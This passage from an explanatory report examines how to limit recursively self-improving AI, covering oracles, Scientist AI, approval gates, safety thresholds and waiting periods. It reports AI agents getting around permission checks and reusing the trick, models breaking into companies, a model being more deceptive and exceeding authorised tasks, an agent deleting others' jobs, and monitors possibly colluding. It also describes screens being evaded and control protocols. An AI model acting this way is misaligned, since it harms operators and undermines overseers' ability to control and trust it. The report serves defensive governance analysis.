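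*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that both get around a permission check. One does it once and keeps no record. The other saves the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again. A model trained on that work may also learn the trick. This kind of fault persists if the process for choosing improvements rewards agents for finishing tasks and ignores whether they broke rules.

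Checking every generation helps less if the checks share a blind spot. If the checks on three generations each had an independent 90% chance of catching a fault, only one fault in a thousand would get through all three. But if the first AI checker missed a fault because it had the same weakness as the author, a checker descended from it would probably miss the fault too.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this process. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, later versions of an agent inherited an instruction to skip a security check. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. This is good evidence that screening can fail against repeated attempts,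 but it is not evidence that Claude would do this unasked or that the same data would make a frontier model misaligned.

The larger fear is that a fault in a frontier model could pass unnoticed through several generations and get worse each time. Gong and colleagues concede that existing safety studies do not necessarily show this happening. In Anthropic's own measurements, the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 case has instead generally declined from one released model to the next, and is lowest in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

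Mythos 5 was an exception to that decline, and human decisions probably contributed. Anthropic trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and one without. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

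In that case, the company could trace the probable cause because it had kept both versions and knew how their training differed. Tracing a fault would be harder if AI had written much of the training material over several generations. Gong and colleagues warn that removing the original source of a fault may not remove what later systems have already learned from it. To find every affected model, a developer would need a record of which model wrote each successor's data, tests and code.

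## Can AI stay useful if it is not free to act?

If people can't check everything an AI agent does, they can let it do less. The strictest proposals let an AI system only answer questions, while looser ones let it act but require people to approve some actions. Systems under the strictest limits give up much of what makes agents valuable and will probably lose to less restricted competitors. Limiting the few actions that nobody can undo sacrifices much less of that value, and some limits work even if the agent's owner doesn't want any.

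### Systems that only answer questions

An oracle is an AI system that affects the world only through its answers. The people running it can keep it off the internet and decide what to do with each answer. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Limiting AI's freedom to act works best when the answers people need from it are hard to find but easy to check. Mathematicians could have accepted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture from a system they didn't trust, because they could check it themselves. People can't check a plan for reforming a country's pensions in the same way.

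Answers can also influence what people do. Suppose an oracle forecasts that a company's shares will fall, and investors read the forecast and sell. The forecast then comes true partly because the oracle made it. If its developers reward forecasts that come true, they also reward the oracle for causing the events it predicts.

One partial remedy is to hide some answers at random from everyone and train the oracle only on the accuracy of those answers. The oracle then gets no reward for swaying investors, because nobody sees the forecasts used to train it. This works only for questions whose true answers will become known anyway, such as next month's share price. It also doesn't prevent misuse, such as a user asking an honest oracle how to make a nerve agent.

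### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed training an AI that never acquires goals, whereas older proposals often imagined confining an AI that had its own. This "Scientist AI" would estimate what is true and leave people to decide what to do about it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how it would work.

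Scientist AI's design starts with the training data. If a website says a wild mushroom is safe to eat, an ordinary language model learns to write sentences like that one. Scientist AI would record only that the website made the claim, and would treat the mushroom's safety as an unknown to work out.

How much the claim counts depends on who made it. If half of all such mushrooms are safe, and a careful field guide calls 95% of the safe ones and only 5% of the poisonous ones safe, then reading the claim there raises the probability of safety from 50% to 95%. The same claim from a market trader who calls every mushroom safe leaves the probability at 50%. The Predictor, the central component of Scientist AI, would estimate these updated probabilities, called posterior probabilities, for any claim that people can put into words. A second component, the Explainer, would suggest possible reasons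 behind the evidence, such as the trader's wish to sell his stock. The Predictor would then estimate how likely each reason is, and people could read the reasons.

Developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. This would also rule out choosing between two versions by checking which one's published forecasts came true. The Predictor could still foresee that a gloomy forecast would frighten investors, but nothing in its training would have favoured frightening them.

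Before releasing an answer, a separate program would use the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the chance of some specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase exceeded a set threshold, the program would withhold the answer.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

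If we group all possible Predictors with similar training scores, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Those figures are invented, because nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many consistent false reassurances, which are unlikely to arise by accident. But a single hidden goal could produce them all. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a pattern would be rare whatever its cause, and that their training does not encourage it. They concede that the network might still hold beliefs that never appear in its explanations. The proof is a good reason to build and test the system, but only weak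 grounds for trusting it before those tests.

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim covers only hidden goals inside the Predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that somebody builds on top of it.

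By the end of July 2026, LawZero had a mathematical argument and was developing components, but it had no finished Scientist AI to compare with a frontier model. The July paper lists requirements for the software that labels the training data but does not give a complete algorithm. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components.

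LawZero hopes to use the system as a guardrail that checks the actions other companies' agents propose and blocks harmful ones. It also expects the system to help researchers by suggesting hypotheses. The guardrail could be the more important use, because it would let an agent keep acting while the system checked it. The two would be trained differently, so they would be less likely to share a blind spot.

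### Services that end with the job

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that very capable AI has to be one agent with one lasting goal. He describes a collection of services that each do a limited task with limited time and resources. To design a bridge, one service might propose shapes, another might test them against wind and traffic, and a third might estimate the cost. Engineers would choose between the results, and none of the services would keep working on the bridge afterwards. Together, such services could do as much as a single general system.

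Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes a similar ambition for very advanced systems that focus on particular problems, "tend towards the domain specific" and do not have a high degree of autonomy.

Drexler's description fits how companies buy AI better than how they build it. One general model now does the work of thousands of services, and OpenAI's always-on "dots" don't stop after one job. A set of services can also behave like an agent if a program keeps passing each result to the next service without ever stopping. So the limits have to apply to the whole system, including what it may spend and which machines it may control.

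### Why developers build agents anyway

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would work out the same route and then drive. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers can nearly always separate working out an answer from acting on it, so he expected advanced AI to stop at displaying its results.

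The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly because waiting for human approval slows a company down. By Amdahl's law, if a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, speeding up the rest can at most double the company's pace, while a rival that removes the person has no such limit. People can also become the weak part of a team. In chess contests between teams that each combined people and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the person's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

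Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A scientist who can choose her next experiment learns faster than one who must work from a fixed set of results. Since an agent can always choose to only answer questions, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that if a user asks a very capable AI tool for the best plan, that plan may be to put the AI itself in charge of carrying it out.

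A short program can turn a predictor into an agent. For example, it could repeatedly query the predictor for the action most likely to double a company's profits, carrying out each action before the next query. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not rule out this use.

Branwen was right that the market would favor agents. Frontier developers now compete to sell them, which If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes to user demand. His argument about intelligence shows less than it seems to, because many of the actions he has in mind, such as choosing which training examples to study or how long to think, need no access to a bank account or a robot arm. An agent also matches the best tool only if it refrains from acting when it should, which the models that broke into real companies in 2026 failed to do.

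His argument about speed depends on what share of the total time people take up. It is very strong against an AI that may only give advice, but much weaker against one that has to ask about only a few actions a day.

### An agent that runs a laboratory

Suppose an agent runs a laboratory that breeds bacteria to break down plastic waste. It reads the measurements, plans the experiments and operates the equipment. Ruth Adler, the safety officer, has to approve a few of its actions. The agent can take the rest without approval as long as they stay within fixed limits.

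| Action | Cost of a mistake | What the agent needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the laboratory's measurements | Some wasted computing | Nothing |
| Run an experiment in a sealed tank | A spoiled batch | Nothing, within a fixed range of temperatures |
| Order supplies | Money, up to a known amount | To stay under $500 an order and $2,000 a week |
| Change the steriliser's settings | Live bacteria in the waste | Adler's approval |
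| Send live bacteria out of the building | Possibly no way to get them back | Adler's approval |

These limits should be enforced outside the model. The purchasing software blocks orders above the cap, and the steriliser accepts new settings only with Adler's key. A line in the agent's instructions would be much weaker, since reminders lost their effect within a few steps in Anthropic's replays of the 2026 break-ins.

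The weekly cap prevents the agent from evading the $500 limit by splitting a large purchase into small ones. If the agent starts ten helper agents, they have to share its cap; otherwise the laboratory has in effect raised the cap tenfold.

The rules also have to depend on what an action does, not just on which tool the agent uses. A box of gloves and a gene for a toxin might both cost $200, but only the gloves should go through without a person's approval. Reading a tank's temperature is harmless, while reading a patient's medical file discloses information that nobody can make private again.

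Letting the agent do easy jobs alone and having people check the difficult ones would miss some dangerous actions, because difficulty is a poor guide to danger. Planning a forty-step experiment is hard, but a bad plan for a sealed tank wastes only one batch. Turning off the steriliser takes one command and could release bacteria. A rule based on difficulty would send Adler the plan and let the command through. It would also need revising with every new model as difficult jobs became easy, even though released bacteria would be no easier to recover.

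Sorting actions by reversibility also saves time. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and Adler spends 30 seconds on each, she needs more than eight hours. If she reviews only the irreversible ones, and there are five, she can spend 20 minutes on each and finish in 100 minutes. Even if the agent stopped during every approval, ten hours of work would take only a sixth longer. A rival laboratory with no approvals would save only that extra time, which might not be worth the risk of an escape. In high-speed share trading, where even a second's delay would be ruinous, a cap on losses works better than approval.

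The laboratory can also make more actions reversible, so that fewer need Adler's attention. It can keep backups, try new settings on a spare tank, or hold each order for a day so that someone can cancel it.

The rule has two weaknesses. Somebody has to foresee which actions are irreversible, and the Australian scientists who released cane toads did not. A series of reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible one, as when a laboratory gives the agent one more task each month until nobody on the staff can run the place without it. An occasional week of running it by hand would show whether that had happened. (In AI research, putting a successor model to work would belong on the list of actions that need approval.)

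In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows as people give AI systems more control. They call a system "fully autonomous" if it can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. Adler's agent would count as semi-autonomous.

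Their claim is too simple to hold in every case. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and a passenger who grabbed the wheel would probably make the ride more dangerous. But the cars drive only where Waymo has prepared the service and where their permits allow. Their record supports firm limits on where a system may act more than it supports having a person approve each action. Such limits are compatible with Mitchell's proposal.

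### When approval becomes a habit

After approving 500 sound requests in a row, Adler might stop reading new ones. Branwen gives the example of drivers who follow a navigation app without thinking, and warns that military staff who oversee drones could likewise start approving decisions without checking them. Someone who no longer does the work also gradually loses the knowledge she needs to spot a bad request.

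A safer agent can make this worse, because people may miss more problems when problems are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Airports test whether security staff are paying attention by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays they examine. A laboratory could similarly plant bad requests, locked so that no one could carry them out. If Adler approved four of ten planted requests, her employer would know that her approval was unreliable and could give her more time or a second reviewer. Without such a test, a record of 500 approvals could mean either that the agent was performing very well or that no one was checking its requests.

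Armstrong has warned that an AI's summary of its own proposal could leave out the main drawback, so Adler should see the steriliser's readings as well as the agent's account of them.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft proposes building limits into the model's own behaviour. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if it can only complete it by working around the rules.

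That last rule addresses what went wrong in the 2026 break-ins, where models kept working on tasks they should have abandoned. A failure the model reports wastes an hour or two, while a workaround that deletes a customer's account may do much more harm. Customers may still complain that a model that gives up is less useful.

Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, so it is not known whether models will follow its rules. The company intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. It could test the trained models by setting tasks that they can finish only by breaking a rule, and publish how often they stop. Adler's locked steriliser would still be useful, because it works even when training has failed.

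Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that the code covers Microsoft's own models but not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. A customer who finds the rules inconvenient could therefore switch models without changing supplier.

### Limits that apply to anyone's AI

Other developers may build unrestricted agents whatever Microsoft or LawZero does, and laws on frontier developers may not cover all of them. But to act in the physical world, an agent usually needs goods, money or machines that belong to someone else. The owner can check the agent's request without knowing which model sent it or how its developer trained it. This doesn't help against an agent that breaks into a badly defended network, because it never sends the owner a request.

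Companies that make DNA to order are a good place for such a check. They can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and find out who the customer is. But in 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

In most places this screening is voluntary. An American framework from 2024 applied to buyers who used federal research money, but a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would make screening compulsory in the EU. Requiring suppliers to screen would still miss anyone with a desktop machine that makes DNA, unless the machine's manufacturer also had to build in the same check.

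Banks are under firmer rules. Since 2019, EU law has required two independent proofs of identity for most online payments, and each approval must be tied to the exact amount and recipient. An agent approved to pay €80 to a glove supplier can't use that approval to send €8,000 to somebody else. American banks must verify who opens an account, but no federal law requires this kind of approval for each online payment. Neither system helps much if an account's owner gives the agent the codes.

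The law on identifying agents is less developed. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. It does not require agents to identify themselves to a website's software. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Engineers have been drafting standards that would let an agent sign its requests, linking them to its owner. A criminal's agent would not sign, so the standards would stop it only at websites that refused unsigned risky requests.

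The oldest protections are for machines. EU law requires an emergency stop on most of them. On 20 January 2027, a new Machinery Regulation will replace the current directive and add rules for safety functions that rely on machine learning. The US has no workplace safety standard specifically for robots, so inspectors apply general rules, such as those on guarding moving parts and cutting the power during repairs.

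A well-designed stop button cuts power to the motors through its own circuit, so software can't override it, however capable the AI is. This works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor. But a two-legged robot that lost power would fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. It has to lower itself under control first, so the person is relying on some of its software. Engineers can keep that software simple and separate from the AI that decides what the robot does.

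## Can the self-improvement loop be slowed?

A frontier developer can limit how its AI helps build better AI by deciding which models its researchers may use, how soon they may use them, and who has to agree. It can't stop the process with a single switch, because the process involves the whole company's staff, models and chips. The steps companies had taken by early December 2026 would probably delay very capable AI by a few weeks at most. Making researchers wait longer to use new models would delay it more, especially if each new model turned out to be much better at research than the last.

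### Research ability as a danger threshold

Frontier developers publish safety policies that list dangerous abilities and set out what the company will do once a model has them. Helping someone build a biological weapon is an obvious example. The lists also include AI research because, although it harms nobody directly, it could bring all the other dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for them.

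The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Company | Threshold | Planned response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | AI progress goes twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI helped much, plausibly because of AI | Have four security and oversight projects finished by then |
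| OpenAI, "High" | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI outdoes human research scientists, or a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security |
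| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still tighter security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

Anthropic has the lowest numerical threshold and a mild response. OpenAI has the strictest response, but its threshold is much higher, at a fivefold speed-up. A doubling of the rate of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

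Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains that Anthropic's earlier, stricter policy would have made it stop training a model that reached a set threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In February 2026, the company replaced such commitments with goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and on which it grades itself, according to a news story reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the old commitments were always less firm than they looked, because the company had reserved the right to revise them if other developers made no such commitments. OpenAI's framework has a similar escape clause.

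### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that rating. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified the threshold after readers found the wording about doubling the rate of progress unclear.

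Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had on 15 July and put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR, which reviewed a private version and other confidential data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz notes that by late September the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold for its next major model. In early November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

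These judgements are hard to reconcile partly because the measurement is so coarse. METR's alternative estimates of the acceleration ran from 1.1 to 2.9, too wide a range to show whether a company is just below 2 or just above it. It also matters how much of the acceleration AI caused. If progress were 1.9 times as fast and AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.7 times as fast. But Cotra explains that, under the definition, the acceleration need only be "plausibly" due to AI, and a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed also counts. On that looser reading, 1.9 is close enough to make her view reasonable.

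A threshold based on the rate of progress also triggers late. Suppose progress doubled in speed on 1 January and Anthropic needed six months of new models to be sure of the trend. By then, it would have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

Tests of individual models could give an earlier warning, but models keep solving nearly everything in them, and then the tests cannot measure further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In CoBench, Anthropic's newest test of these abilities, a model must find the cause of technical problems that the company's staff have already solved. The company thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*,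 reports August scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. CoBench uses real work but, like TasteVal, does not test whether a model can choose which problems to work on.

Anthropic treats the twofold threshold as an early warning. What it fears most is a feedback loop that multiplies effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion within a year, which is 10 to 33 doublings. The four projects it wants to finish before reaching the threshold are:

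- ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- a central record of all critical AI development, which AI searches for signs of trouble
- systematic checks of how its models behave, including studies of their inner workings
- an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than outsiders do when it pays them to try

The second of these was far from complete in August. Staff manually reviewed about 50 records of agents' work a week, and monitoring did not cover everyone who used the company's most sensitive computers. One unmonitored agent on those computers had deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. So if Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, it did so before finishing the work it had planned to finish first.

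Mowshowitz expects companies to take such thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model crossed one in a way that looked harmless, he thinks the company would probably rewrite the threshold. He thinks it should honour the threshold anyway, because a commitment is useful only if it holds when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's present policy does not oblige the company to stop anything when a model crosses the threshold, which gives it less reason to rewrite the threshold but also makes the threshold less useful for slowing self-improvement.

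### Amodei's two essays

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down before any threshold required it. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over computers across the entire internet.

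He had not supported the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can act, deceive and cheat, so researchers now have something to study. An extra year or two, he wrote, could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training altogether.

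In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. It has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

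### The arithmetic of waiting

If a company had to stop all work on a successor during the waiting period, the effect would be easy to calculate:

generations per year = 12 ÷ (months to build a generation + months of waiting)

| Waiting period | If a generation takes one month | If a generation takes six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 2 |
| 14 days | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| 60 days | 4 | 1.5 |
| 75 days | 3.4 | 1.4 |
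| 90 days | 3 | 1.3 |

The same wait matters much more when development is fast. A 75-day wait cuts the number of generations in a given period by more than two-thirds if each takes a month to develop, but by less than a third if each takes six months. The wait also limits how many generations are possible in a year, however fast development becomes. Even if AI could build its successor in an afternoon, making every model wait 75 days before helping with the next would allow fewer than five generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow about 26.

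But Amodei's rule would not stop all the work, because researchers could carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model doubles the speed of research and would need six months to build its successor. During a 75-day wait, researchers using the old model would get as much done as they would have in 37 or 38 days with the new one, so the successor would arrive a little over a month late. If the new model speeds up research by only 20%, the delay would be about 12 days.

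The wait sets a company back only a little while models improve slowly, and sets it back most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. This is sensible in a brake, because a runaway is most likely when models are speeding up that work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the effect in more detail. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

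In both cases, the total delay is roughly one or two waiting periods, far less than one for every generation. That is too little by Amodei's own standard. He thought an extra year or two would make a great difference, but his proposed law would provide a few months unless the agency made the wait much longer.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14 days. He compares them to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the only safe thing is to stop. He supposes the loop might need six more generations to reach an extremely dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, even if all research stops during each wait.

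### What counts as a new model?

Anthropic's 14 days apply to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", and the proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities". Someone has to decide which models qualify. Suppose the rule covered any model that scored five points higher than the previous one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company could build five models in a row, each four points better than the last, and gain 20 points without waiting. An agency could close that loophole by comparing each model with the last one that had completed the wait.

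Choosing the right test is harder. On Anthropic's version of the index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On CoBench, the test of research problems, it was more than 12 percentage points ahead. A rule based on the general index might let Model 2 skip the waiting period as a minor update, although the company built it for internal use and it is unusually good at the AI research the rule is meant to slow. A waiting period should therefore depend on how much a model helps with AI research as well as on its overall score.

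The effect of a waiting period also depends on when it starts. Anthropic's begins once a model has finished training, but a partly trained version may already be better than the last model. Developers can also make a finished model more useful by giving it better tools, which requires no new training.

Anthropic will keep each new model out of research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, but can still use it for security, alignment and products. The boundary between capabilities research and this other work is blurred. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers grew partly out of safety research, and it also made the chatbots useful enough to sell. Similarly, if an engineer asks the new model to fix a bug in code shared by the safety and capabilities teams, the fix helps both.

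An outsider who could read the records of how staff used the model would at least catch obvious violations. Amodei's September plan calls for evaluators from groups such as METR to work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. He describes this as the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and Anthropic has begun doing it.

A rule that binds only the new model's maker has another gap. If the model goes on sale during the wait, rivals could use it in their own research while its maker could not. The proposed law would avoid this by restricting what anyone may do with the model.

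Fourteen days may also be too short to learn much about a new model. That would be enough time to run many automated tests, but METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, about as long as the proposed legal wait. Anthropic took about three months to discover its models' break-ins.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, because it applies regardless of which model is used. Under Tadepalli's formula, in which software progress depends on compute to the power of 0.45, halving research compute would slow progress by about 27%. However, someone would have to distinguish chips used for research from chips used to serve customers.

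### A delayed training run and a shelved model

In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay has a median effect of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of the research continues during the delay. When the run starts in January, researchers can use any better methods they have found since November.

Anthropic said the delay was meant to gain time for safety work, so its length in days is not the only fair measure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, then found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The number is impressive but hard to interpret without knowing how many issues were serious, or how many the company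 would have fixed anyway.

OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already built, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

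This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch, even at a company in a close commercial race, but much weaker evidence that they can slow the self-improvement loop. Withholding a model protects customers, but the loop depends on what the developer's own researchers use, and Model 2 was never meant for customers. To slow the loop, a company would also have to keep a model that fails its tests from being used to develop its successor.

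### The cost of going first

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it argued that a careful company that stopped alone could make the world less safe. If others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

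The argument is reasonable for a long pause but much weaker for a short wait. If Lifland's estimates are right, waiting 14 days per model would delay Anthropic by two to four weeks in total. A company with a lead of several months would still be ahead after that, but one level with its rivals would fall slightly behind. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of a lead, which is why Amodei wants the law to impose it on everyone. The Straits Times interprets the gap between the 14 days he adopted and the 60 to 90 he recommended as a sign of pressure from competition and investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month.

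Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions. He tells new recruits who joined because of a safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to set a good example also makes its rivals race, and that the example is not good enough to justify this. The 14-day experiment is a test of Amodei's theory, which would be much more plausible if OpenAI or Google adopted its own wait within a few months.

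### Who approves the successor?

A waiting period ends even if nobody has looked at the successor model, whereas a requirement for human approval keeps the model out of use until somebody approves it.

Such a requirement must distinguish ordinary development from self-improvement, or people would have to approve everything. Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, AI makes chips do arithmetic more efficiently or writes code to filter data, as it has for years. At the other is full self-improvement, which he thinks no company should allow. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine development from true self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. If configurations matter, the distinction depends partly on how a company arranges the work.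 The same model could be harmless when it speeds up code that a person checks but dangerous when it also rewrites the tests its successor must pass.

In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) draw the line at a system that proposes, carries out, evaluates and adopts changes to itself or its successor without a person involved. The difficult cases fall just short of this. For example, if AI does the first three steps and a manager clicks a button to adopt the result, a person is involved but may understand very little about the change.

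Their plan, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is meant to give people decisions they can realistically make. The research AI can act only through a gateway, which is ordinary software that allows operations approved in advance, records each one and can halt the work. Two other AI systems monitor the research AI, one from the same developer and one from another.

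| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| How risky each kind of action is | The company's researchers, before a project starts |
| Whether a routine action may go ahead | The monitor from the same developer |
| Whether a non-routine action may go ahead | Both monitors, plus people who read a written case if the action is hard to reverse |
| Whether to freeze the work | Any monitoring system, on its own |
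| Whether to lift a freeze | A person on an outside review panel |
| Whether to create a successor or put it to use | People, every time |

Changing the next model's training process, or the tests used to evaluate it, would count as hard to reverse. The outside panel would answer to a government body and could bypass the company's board.

A monitor from the same developer is capable enough to follow the research model's work but may share its blind spots or even collude with it. A monitor from a rival is less likely to do either, but it would need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. Ginns and colleagues accept that companies might agree to this only if the law required it.

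They tested the plan against five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems had done in real experiments. The plan would have stopped three before they took effect. That is a modest result for a test the designers set themselves, and hypothetical incidents cannot show how the monitors would perform against a model trying to get past them. A better test would be to plant harmless violations in a real research project, as airports do with fake weapons to test their screeners.

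Anthropic already has a simple version of human approval. Before letting its staff use Model 2 widely, the company formally reviewed the model and tried it in a few places with better controls. The review was much shorter than the one before a public release, consisted mostly of discussions among senior people, and relied mainly on tests of earlier versions.

Even if a new generation arrived every month, people would have only 12 successors a year to approve, so they could spend weeks on each. The time they actually spent would depend on who they were and how long the rules allowed. Managers who answer to investors might approve a model in an afternoon. A 75-day waiting period would remove the reason to hurry, because approving the model early would not let the company use it for research any sooner.

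## What can laws and agreements between states do?

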